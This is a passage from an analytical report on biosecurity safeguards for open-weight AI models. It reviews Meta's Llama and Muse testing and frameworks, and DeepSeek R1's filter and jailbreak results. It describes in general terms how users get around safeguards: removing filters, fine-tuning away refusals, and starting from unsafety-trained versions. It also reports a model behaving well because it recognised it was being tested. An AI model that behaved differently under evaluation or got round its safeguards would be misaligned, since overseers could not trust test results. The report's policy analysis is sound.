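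The developer also has to decide how much to reveal about a problem. Software companies often withhold the details of a security flaw until a fix is available. But people with private copies of a model can refuse any fix, so a detailed public warning might help those who want to misuse it. A vague warning, however, gives hosts little to act on. The best compromise is probably to tell large hosts and governments privately, although the developer may not know about every host.

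The developer can still take down its download page. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) notes that stopping downloads slows the spread of a harmful model, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. A replacement should win over ordinary users, who generally want the newest model, but it won't win over someone who wants the old one because it is less safe.

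### Safeguards that users can decline

Llama Guard, which Meta first released in December 2023, is a well-known companion filter. It is a separate language model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding software can block the unsafe ones. A company that runs Llama on its own servers can place Llama Guard between the model and its customers. Those customers, like the users of a closed model, cannot turn the filter off.

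On a private machine, the user decides whether to run the filter. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to release but trivial for anyone with the model to disable. Tse and colleagues say a filter can still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies a starting point for their own protections. These are good reasons to publish one, but publishing a filter is a much weaker response to biosecurity advice than running one on every request.

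Filters on the developer's own service protect only the people who use that service, though the developer may learn something from the misuse it sees there. Companies that run the model elsewhere have to arrange their own protection. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that some developers and businesses will need extra safeguards to match those built into its products.

Licences and use policies are the legal equivalent. A licence sets the terms for using or redistributing a model, and a use policy lists prohibited uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, which impose few conditions, and 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, such as Llama's. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate use policy.

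A use policy may have little legal force if the licence is permissive. The same paper argues that Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, grants rights too broad to allow limits on use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 together with a usage policy. If the argument is right, the policy states what OpenAI wants from users, but OpenAI may have a weak legal case against someone who ignores it.

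Stricter licence wording would have limited effect. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) observes that open licences rely mainly on enforcement after someone has broken the terms, which makes them relatively weak as contracts. The owner must first discover the breach, which is difficult when someone is using a private copy. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to deter someone willing to commit mass murder.

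Licence terms also tend to disappear as people build on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application had a permissive licence that dropped the restrictive clauses. Much of this is probably carelessness, but the next user may still never see the original rules. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises owners who need compliance to add contracts or control who can download the model.

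Licences are more useful against large companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. The GLM-5.3 licence, for example, requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. This could influence how the biggest hosts run the model, but smaller hosts and individuals face no similar requirement.

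Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can refuse to carry a model, including versions altered for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones, who can look for a copy elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that the sites struggle to identify all the models that break their rules. Sites receive so many uploads that they have to rely largely on the uploaders' descriptions, and someone sharing a dangerous version has little reason to describe it honestly.

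### Measures that still apply

Developers have little control over a model once its weights are public, so they have to do most of their safety work beforehand. Because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the EU's code of practice encourages their developers to concentrate on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and telling other companies about the risks, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

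AISI's researchers considered two techniques especially important: filtering the training data, which reduces the risk, and audits with full access to the model, which measure it. Filtering doesn't rely on a separate safeguard that a user could switch off. If a model has never learned something, the user has to supply the missing knowledge through more training or by giving the model documents to read. How hard this is depends on the subject and the quality of the filtering.

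Testing before release works for both closed and open-weight models, but an open-weight developer has to test for more. The developer of a closed model can test it as users will meet it, with the filters on. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to estimate the most that a well-resourced user could get out of the model by altering its weights. AISI likewise considers it crucial that developers do adversarial fine-tuning, which means training their own model as an attacker might.

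Staged release lets a developer learn some of what it would otherwise learn only after publishing the weights. Z.AI, for example, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, Cornelißen reports, the model had become better at finding software security flaws than the company had planned. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, and others then got access through Z.AI's servers. Z.AI released the weights on 28 August, after what IT之家 describes as two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

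The concern in that case was hacking, and two weeks may have been long enough to learn something useful about it. Biological risks take longer to test. The laboratory sessions of the 153-person trial alone ran for eight weeks, so a two-week delay leaves time for benchmarks and perhaps some adversarial fine-tuning, but not for a comparable trial. Staged release also helps only if the developer is willing to halt it, because the earlier stages offer no further protection once the developer publishes the weights.

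Developers can give the weights only to vetted researchers, which is an option between hosting the model and publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues also discuss splitting a model so that part of it stays on the developer's servers, or tying it to particular hardware. These methods are immature, and a model that people cannot run without the developer is not open-weight in the usual sense.

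Withholding a dangerous model's weights is the most reliable way to keep it out of private hands, as long as nobody steals them. It also gives up the benefits of open weights, including outside safety research. Tse and colleagues would suspend release whenever a model crossed a red line, a level of danger they consider unacceptable. If a developer discovers only after publication that a model has crossed that line, they write, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, because the release is irreversible.

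### Controls outside the model

DNA synthesis screening is an important control outside the model. When a company that makes custom DNA screens an order, it compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer is legitimate. These checks work the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Liu and colleagues therefore list stronger screening among the measures that work for both closed and open-weight models.

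Screening of DNA orders has gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, noted in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) that the law did not require screening and that some DNA synthesis companies didn't do it. The databases used for screening can also be incomplete. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that benchtop machines, which make DNA in the user's laboratory, may bypass the companies' checks. It recommends building screening into the machines.

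Other outside controls include checks on people who buy specialised equipment, disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles. Governments and other industries are responsible for most of these, but AI developers can help. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers share information about AI-enabled threats with DNA companies and work with them on better screening tools. Open-weight developers usually have less to share, because they can report their test results but cannot see what people attempt on private copies.

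Defenders of open weights can point to evidence that deployment safeguards on closed models fail too. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made safeguards more robust but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. The Frontier Model Forum's own list of weaknesses includes filters that miss harmful requests and block legitimate science, and identity checks that people can pass with stolen credentials. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models without other measures moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

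These are good arguments against treating a closed model as safe, and for spending more on outside controls, which are useful whatever developers decide about weights. They are less convincing as arguments that publishing the weights makes little difference. When a safeguard on a closed model fails, the developer may notice and can repair it for everyone. An open-weight developer may never learn of the failure, and people who prefer the old version can keep using it after a repair. Outside controls reduce the harm in both cases, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-enabled threats. A developer that uses them to justify publishing a dangerous model is therefore relying on protections that other people run and that nobody has tested much for this purpose.

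## What did Meta test before releasing its open models?

From 2023 to 2025, Meta published the weights of its Llama models. It ran a substantial human trial for Llama 3, disclosed much less about Llama 4, and wrote company-wide rules for deciding which models were safe to release. In 2026 it launched a closed family of models, Muse Spark, and six months later it published the weights of one of them.

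### The Llama 3 uplift study

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and performed about as well as GPT-4, then one of the leading closed models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, describes a planning exercise that compared people who had Llama 3 with people who had only the internet.

Teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams were low-skill, with no formal training, and others were moderate-skill, with some training and practical experience in science or operations. The teams with Llama 3 could also use the internet, and Meta connected the model to web search, software for running code and a collection of scientific papers. These tools made the test more demanding and more realistic, since anyone who downloads the weights can add similar ones.

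Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each stage of the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. To limit any one expert's influence, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts typically score separately, see how the others judged and then revise their scores. Meta combined the results into one score per plan.

Meta found no significant uplift for the Llama teams as a whole, for either the 70-billion or 405-billion-parameter model, or for either chemical or biological plans. It concluded that there was a low risk that the release would add to the danger of chemical or biological attacks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended using the internet as the baseline in an essay published on the day of the release. He argued that the first question is whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people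 can quickly find on Google.

How reassuring this is depends on the number of teams, which the paper doesn't give. Meta says it ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and that its sample was large enough. But the paper doesn't say what size of effect the sample was large enough to detect. With 10 teams in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.3 standard deviations or more. A model that helpful would lift an average team above roughly 90% of the teams without it. With 50 teams in each group, the detectable difference falls to just under 0.6 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above about 71% of the others, so a null result would be much more informative. These group sizes are illustrations, not estimates of Meta's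 sample.

The biology results are weaker evidence than the overall result because they come from only some of the teams. Meta could have resolved most of this uncertainty by publishing the number of teams and a confidence interval, neither of which would help an attacker.

The finding is still believable because it agrees with RAND's planning study and with the main result of the 153-person laboratory trial, which used much better models than Llama 3. It would have been surprising if Llama 3 had helped novices much. Meta also tested moderate-skill teams, which is valuable because the laboratory trials tested only novices.

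### Which version of the model did people use?

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had asked NTIA to keep high-risk weights out of wide circulation, criticised the study. Its *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) credited Meta for testing voluntarily. But as far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version with safety training, which the group considered a test for a closed model, not an open one. It saw no evidence that Meta had tested whether the model could assist with biological weapons after someone removed its guardrails, as outside developers had removed Llama 2's.

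In the paper, Meta says the teams used "Llama 3 models" with tools attached, but doesn't say whether those models had gone through refusal training or how often they declined to help. If the models often refused, some of the Llama teams in effect had only the internet to work with, and the study would have found little uplift however much the models knew.

Refusals may not have been decisive, since Brent and McKelvey later questioned Llama 3.1 405B and got what they judged to be accurate technical guidance. Its refusals apparently did not hinder these two knowledgeable people much, but low-skill participants may have had more trouble.

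The criticism is stronger because the paper also reports that Meta published two versions of each model, only one of which had safety training. The pre-trained version had only learned to predict text, while the post-trained version had also learned to follow instructions and received the safety training at that stage. Someone who wanted a Llama model without refusals could therefore start from the pre-trained version and would have no safety training to remove. The pre-trained version works poorly as an assistant until someone teaches it to follow instructions, but many people know how to do that, and they can leave out the safety training.

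Testing a model without refusals would have addressed the Center for AI Policy's main complaint, but it would not have covered an attacker who trains the model on more biological material, a case the Johns Hopkins center had pointed out earlier that year. Adversarial fine-tuning can cover both cases, but Meta reported no adversarial fine-tuning for biology in its paper.

The paper also describes how Meta filtered the training data. Meta removed adult sites, domains ranked as harmful under its safety standards, and sites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information. This may have removed some hazardous biology, but Meta does not describe a filter aimed at it. Most of the material that worries biosecurity specialists is in scientific literature, which a filter for harmful websites would probably not remove.

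### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. The model card, which describes the models and their limitations, has a short passage on chemical, biological and other weapons. In it, Meta says it used expert-designed and other targeted evaluations to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase malicious actors' ability to plan or carry out attacks. Meta also mentions further red-teaming for answers that broke its content policies.

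The passage gives no scores, baseline or number of participants, doesn't identify the version tested, and describes the evaluations too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether they resembled the Llama 3 study. Meta added in its launch post that it had used data filtering during pre-training, but didn't specify what it had filtered out. Readers therefore can't check the Llama 4 result. Llama 3's disclosure also had serious gaps, but readers could work out which comparison Meta had made.

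A model card should state exactly which model produced each result, because the version tested may differ from the version released. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores on some benchmarks, and the public version did not do as well. Those benchmarks measured ordinary performance, and there is no suggestion that Meta did the same with its biological tests.

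### Two frameworks for release decisions

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, two months before Llama 4. The framework starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as a known biological weapon becoming available to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta identifies threat scenarios, which are ways someone could cause it. Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels based on how much it would contribute to those scenarios.

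Meta's critical risk level covered models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, if Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned deployment. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of succeeding with existing tools and a 5% chance with the model. The model makes a successful attack five times as likely, but it doesn't uniquely enable one, because the group might have succeeded anyway. The high level was meant to cover cases like this, where a model gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling anyone to complete it.

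In 2026 Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". The names of the levels stayed the same, but the tests and consequences changed.

| Level | 2025 test | 2025 consequence | 2026 test | 2026 consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable; deploy only after reducing it to moderate or lower |
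| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario | Do not release unless mitigations reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute | Deploy |

At the high risk level, Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is small despite the weaker wording, because the first framework also allowed a release once mitigations had reduced the risk. The change at the critical level is larger. Meta originally promised to stop development, but it now allows development to continue under conditions that it judges for itself.

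Other changes make the rules stricter. The tests for both upper levels now use "substantially contribute", which is easier to meet than "uniquely enable". The 2026 framework also covers only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Like the fixed date in OpenAI's threshold, this wording keeps other companies' latest models out of the baseline.

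The most useful change for open weights is that Meta's assessments now "typically" use a model from before any safety mitigations. These assessments set the risk level that determines which protections the model needs. This addresses much of the Center for AI Policy's criticism. Meta also says it designs evaluations to account for how someone might enhance a model's capabilities, and that it aims for maximum elicitation, which means getting the model's best possible performance. Adversarial fine-tuning would fit that description, but so would better prompts and tools.

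Meta's framework uses the same three risk levels for open and closed models, whereas Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open weights. The framework requires protections that suit the way a model is deployed, so it could give much the same result if Meta is strict about what counts as a mitigation. For a high-risk open model, Meta would then have to show that protections built into the weights were enough.

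Under Meta's framework, the company's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level, and either of them can approve its deployment. Internal governance staff review the process and the board oversees compliance, but no outside body can block a release. The Chief AI Officer also leads model development, and so is responsible both for producing a competitive model and for deciding whether it is too dangerous to publish.

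Meta also promised a preparedness report for every release of a frontier model, open or closed. Each report would include evaluation results, mitigations and the reasons for the release decision. Meta said some changes would call for an updated report, such as moving a model from a closed deployment to an open release.

Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, Meta published a preparedness report for one open-weight model, the Code World Model. Released in September 2025, it is a much smaller model for research on writing and understanding software. Meta concluded that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. This judgement about marginal risk is easier to defend for a specialised research model than for a company's best general-purpose model.

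### The closed Muse Spark models

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept its weights private, although it had released those of the Llama models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as the first in a new family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that now builds the company's leading models. The previous summer, Zuckerberg had written that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

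Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risks acceptable when people used the model through Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Meta reported strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons, and attributed them to filtering of the pre-training data, safety training and guardrails in the surrounding system. If people could download the model, only the data filtering and safety training would still protect against misuse.

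Outside groups contributed to the testing, though their published findings have little to do with biological uplift. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes a benchmark with 5,874 scenarios in four areas, including biosecurity. It measures whether an AI agent chooses dangerous tools under pressure, such as a shortage of resources. Muse Spark was less likely to do so than other leading models. This result is useful for judging an agent working on its own, but it doesn't measure how much the model could help a person who wants to cause harm.

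Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before its launch. It found that the model recognised tests more often than any other it had seen, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave well because it was being evaluated. This may make refusal tests less reliable, since a model might refuse more often when it suspects a test. Biology benchmarks are less affected, unless the model deliberately gives wrong answers.

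The result for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, was more worrying. Meta could not rule out that the model reached the high level for chemical and biological risk before mitigations, and rated it moderate or lower with them. Meta was therefore relying on its mitigations, some of which probably ran on its own servers. The result doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta resumed releasing open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay the same day warning against a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI. He also promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

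Meta trained Muse Glimmer partly by distillation, using the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark, to teach the smaller one. In the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta says that Muse Glimmer falls outside its definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework therefore did not require an assessment, but Meta did one as a precaution and rated the chemical and biological risk moderate or lower.

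Unlike the Llama 4 card, this one includes scores on biological tests. Meta compared the model with two of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and with Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
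| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge), biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Muse Glimmer performs roughly as well as the other small models, and Kimi K3 outperforms it on every test. Meta argues that the release is therefore unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also ran separate tests on the obstacles a real attacker would face, and these gave the same rating.

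The comparison supports a claim about marginal risk, but the absolute scores are less reassuring. If Meta used the same format and scoring, even this small model did considerably better than expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on the virology test. That doesn't establish uplift, but it would be hard to argue that Muse Glimmer lacks relevant knowledge.

Meta lists safety training among Muse Glimmer's protections and recommends that developers add their own guardrails. The model card does not mention adversarial fine-tuning. The comparison with Kimi K3 partly makes up for this, because an attacker willing to alter a model could start with Kimi K3, the stronger of the two, if they had the hardware. But many more people have the 24 GB of graphics memory needed to run Muse Glimmer's compressed version.

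The exemption for models that are not "frontier AI" could become more important if the definition moves up with Meta's best closed model, because Meta could eventually publish models much more capable than Muse Glimmer without having to produce a preparedness report. The voluntary assessment of Muse Glimmer is a good precedent, but the framework doesn't require Meta to do the same for later models.

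### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the version for which Meta could not rule out high biological risk.

In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own. It evaluated the model under its framework, found strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, and concluded that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement includes no biological scores. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

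So the weights came out before the full report. The framework calls only for a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which gives Meta some leeway on timing. But with open weights, the useful time for outsiders to see the evidence is before the weights can be downloaded.

The announcement also doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning or name any outside group that tested the open version. Such a test would be most informative for this model. Muse Spark 1.2 could have qualified for release in a few ways, even though its predecessor had needed mitigations. Better tests might have ruled out the high level. Meta might have removed some capability from the open version. Or it might have decided that data filtering and safety training reduced the risk enough without safeguards on its servers.

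The last of these is a claim about tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard inside the weights survives further training. Extra refusal training is weak support for that claim, and good data filtering would be stronger support. Meta could test either safeguard with adversarial fine-tuning.

An attacker would not need unusual equipment to run the model. Meta advertises that it works on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, which is expensive for an individual but cheap for an organised group. Further training takes more computing power, but Meta invites users to customise the model and points them to software for doing so. Customisation is one of the main attractions of open weights, and most people will use it for harmless purposes. But because altered versions are an expected result of the release, an assessment of the unaltered model covers only part of what Meta has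 made available.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin but places it behind the best Chinese ones. Meta could therefore argue that the release added little to what was already public. But those rankings are for general ability, and a model can be stronger or weaker in biology than it is overall.

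Meta has not gone back to opening all its models. In September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. This would fit a company that withholds its riskiest models, but also one that wants to sell access to its best product.

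### How Meta's conduct compares with the advice

These labels cover Meta's conduct from Llama 3 to Muse Spark Open.

| Advice | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test for biological risk before release | Adopted | A human planning study for Llama 3, targeted evaluations for Llama 4, benchmarks for Muse Glimmer and a framework assessment for Muse Spark Open |
| Test versions that an attacker could create | Partly adopted | The 2026 framework typically tests models before safety mitigations; the Llama 3 paper and the Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer cards report no adversarial fine-tuning for biology |
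| Filter hazardous biology from training data | Partly adopted | Meta reports data filtering for Llama 4 and Muse Spark; the filters described for Llama 3 do not target biology |
| Publish the results | Partly adopted | Scores for Muse Glimmer, but no sample size for Llama 3 and no results for Llama 4 |
| Set a threshold for withholding weights | Adopted | Both frameworks forbid a high-risk release unless mitigations reduce the risk |
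| Release in stages | Partly adopted | Muse Spark 1.2 was a closed model before Meta published its weights |

The label for altered versions is the most debatable. A model from before safety training is a reasonable stand-in for one whose refusals have been removed, and Meta deserves credit for routinely testing one. It is a worse stand-in for a model that an attacker has taught something new, which is the case advisers had raised in 2024. The Muse Spark Open announcement doesn't make clear whether Meta tested altered versions of that model, and a test in the full report could justify a better label.

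"Adopted" also overstates how closely Meta followed the advice on thresholds. Advisers such as NTIA and the Johns Hopkins center wanted the government to be able to restrict a model's weights if the model crossed a threshold. Meta has set a threshold, but it also runs the tests, decides whether a model crosses it and can rewrite the framework, as it did in 2026.

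## What safeguards did DeepSeek release R1 with?

In January 2025, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well on mathematics, coding and science questions as o1, then one of OpenAI's best models. DeepSeek gave R1 some training to avoid harmful answers. It also ran a separate filter on its own service, but the filter did not cover downloaded copies of the model. The company published no safety results with the release. It added a detailed safety report in September 2025, which included no dedicated test of biological risk.

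### The January release

DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes training it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the scoring rewarded correct answers. In the last of four stages, DeepSeek also rewarded harmlessness, scoring both the model's written reasoning and its final answer. This was sensible because users can read R1's reasoning, which could contain dangerous details even if the final answer is harmless.

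The original paper contains very little else about safety. DeepSeek reported results on about 20 benchmarks, none of which measures whether R1 refuses harmful requests. The paper's list of limitations includes R1's habit of mixing languages, but not misuse. The safety training shows up in only one result, on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7%, and DeepSeek thought it could have scored over 70% without that training, which had made it refuse some questions. A factual quiz probably contains few requests for dangerous help, so these refusals provide almost no evidence about biological misuse.

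DeepSeek published seven other models alongside R1, all with less safety training. One was R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Someone who wanted most of R1's reasoning ability without its refusals could start with R1-Zero, much as they could start with Meta's pre-trained Llama models. R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read, but that would only inconvenience a determined user.

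The other six were smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, and skipped the reinforcement learning stage that rewarded harmlessness. Some caution may have carried over from the examples, or from the safety training of the Llama model that the largest one was based on, but DeepSeek published no safety results for any of the six. These models matter because the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, is far too large for an ordinary computer.

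### The later safety report

The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Reviewers had asked for more detail about safety, and DeepSeek responded with a long supplement. The company also acknowledged that further fine-tuning could undo the protections in a public model.

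The supplement describes the filter on DeepSeek's service, which first compares the user's request with a list of keywords. If there is a match, the filter sends the conversation and a set of written rules to another DeepSeek model, V3, which judges whether the service should withdraw the answer. One rule forbids advice on making weapons or "controlled biochemicals". A dangerous request that contained none of the keywords would apparently never reach V3.

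DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on its own set of 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, and DeepSeek found that GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time.

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
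|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

With the filter, R1 compares well with the closed models, whose scores also reflect any filters their developers run. But the filter makes the service less helpful. It raised R1's refusal rate on direct questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, and with it R1 refused 87.3% of the jailbreaks.

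Only the first row matters for a private copy. R1 did only slightly worse than GPT-4o on direct questions, so it clearly had some safety training, but that training almost completely failed under jailbreaks.

DeepSeek says open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no filter. This is true, but it doesn't explain R1's result. Qwen2.5 is also open-weight, and V3 shares R1's base model, yet both gave less than half as many unsafe answers as R1 when DeepSeek tested V3 without its filter. More likely, something in R1's own training made it easier to manipulate, or DeepSeek did too little safety training to keep up with the model's new abilities. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model, also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and describes R1's weaknesses as unsurprising because the model had not had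 extensive safety training.

DeepSeek also concluded that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour "exceptionally well". That is a reasonable description of R1 with the filter, when only 6.6% of its answers were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest share of any model in the comparison.

The report has two larger gaps for biosecurity. First, DeepSeek's description of its test categories mentions terrorism, drugs and cybercrime but not biological weapons, and the report does not measure R1's knowledge of them. Second, the published tests came too late to inform the release. They include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month after R1, and DeepSeek took some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April. DeepSeek may have run other tests before January, but it has not published any.

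### Was R1 willing to help with biological weapons?

The best-known claim about R1's safeguards comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a February 2025 interview on *ChinaTalk*, a podcast on China and technology (Schneider, 2025). Amodei said Anthropic routinely tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said the DeepSeek model did worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

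Amodei added that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous" in this way, though they might be later that year or the next. His claim was therefore about whether the model would answer, and he did not say that the answers would have given anyone substantial uplift.

The claim warrants caution, partly because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Amodei used the same interview to argue for tighter controls on selling chips to China. He also gave no scores and didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked or whether it had used DeepSeek's service or a private copy. All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance* reports that neither company answered questions from the news site TechCrunch.

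Amodei also didn't name the model, but it was probably R1, which DeepSeek had released about two weeks earlier and was the main subject of the conversation. In a submission to the White House the following month, Anthropic (2025) reportedly named R1 as a model that had answered most of its questions about biological weapons.

Anthropic later tested R1-0528, the update that DeepSeek released in May 2025, and found that it performed about as well in biology as the original. Anthropic judged that neither version's capabilities would create materially new risks to national security, but found that both frequently complied with harmful requests, including ones about biological weapons. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, went further in testimony to Congress that June, saying that systems from companies like DeepSeek pose the same risks as American ones without the measures to reduce them,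 and that the main intervention Anthropic could see was to make them conform to Communist Party doctrine. This is overstated, because DeepSeek's service had a filter that blocked a large share of harmful requests, and R1 itself had some safety training.

The narrower claim about biology has since gained support from SecureBio, which doesn't sell a competing model. DeepSeek-V3.1 rarely refused the dangerous questions in SecureBio's benchmark, and no other model refused fewer. V3.1 is a later model than R1, so this doesn't directly confirm Amodei's result, but it does make it easy to believe that an earlier DeepSeek model refused almost nothing.

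### Tests with general harmful requests

Cisco published a separate test less than two weeks after R1's release. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania took 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used an automated method to search for a jailbreak for each. They succeeded with all 50, for less than $50 in total.

This 100% failure rate was the highest in the test, but two American models came close. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% for GPT-4o (whose name it garbles) and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Many news reports presented the failure rate as unique to DeepSeek, but CX Today noted that R1 did not do considerably worse than the Llama and GPT-4o models.

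| Model | Prompts that led to a successful jailbreak |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The results for R1 and Llama 3.1 405B differ by only two prompts, which could easily be chance. The gap between R1 and GPT-4o is probably real, but it is much smaller than the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. That is hard to reconcile with the similar result for Llama, which Meta trained in a more conventional and much more expensive way. Cisco sells third-party guardrails, and it also recommended that companies use them.

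The test isn't informative about biology either. According to SecurityWeek, HarmBench covers chemical weapons, cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and copyright violations. DeepSeek noted in its report that R1 does badly on HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of a famous song. Some of Cisco's 50 successes may therefore have been requests for copyrighted text rather than for dangerous information.

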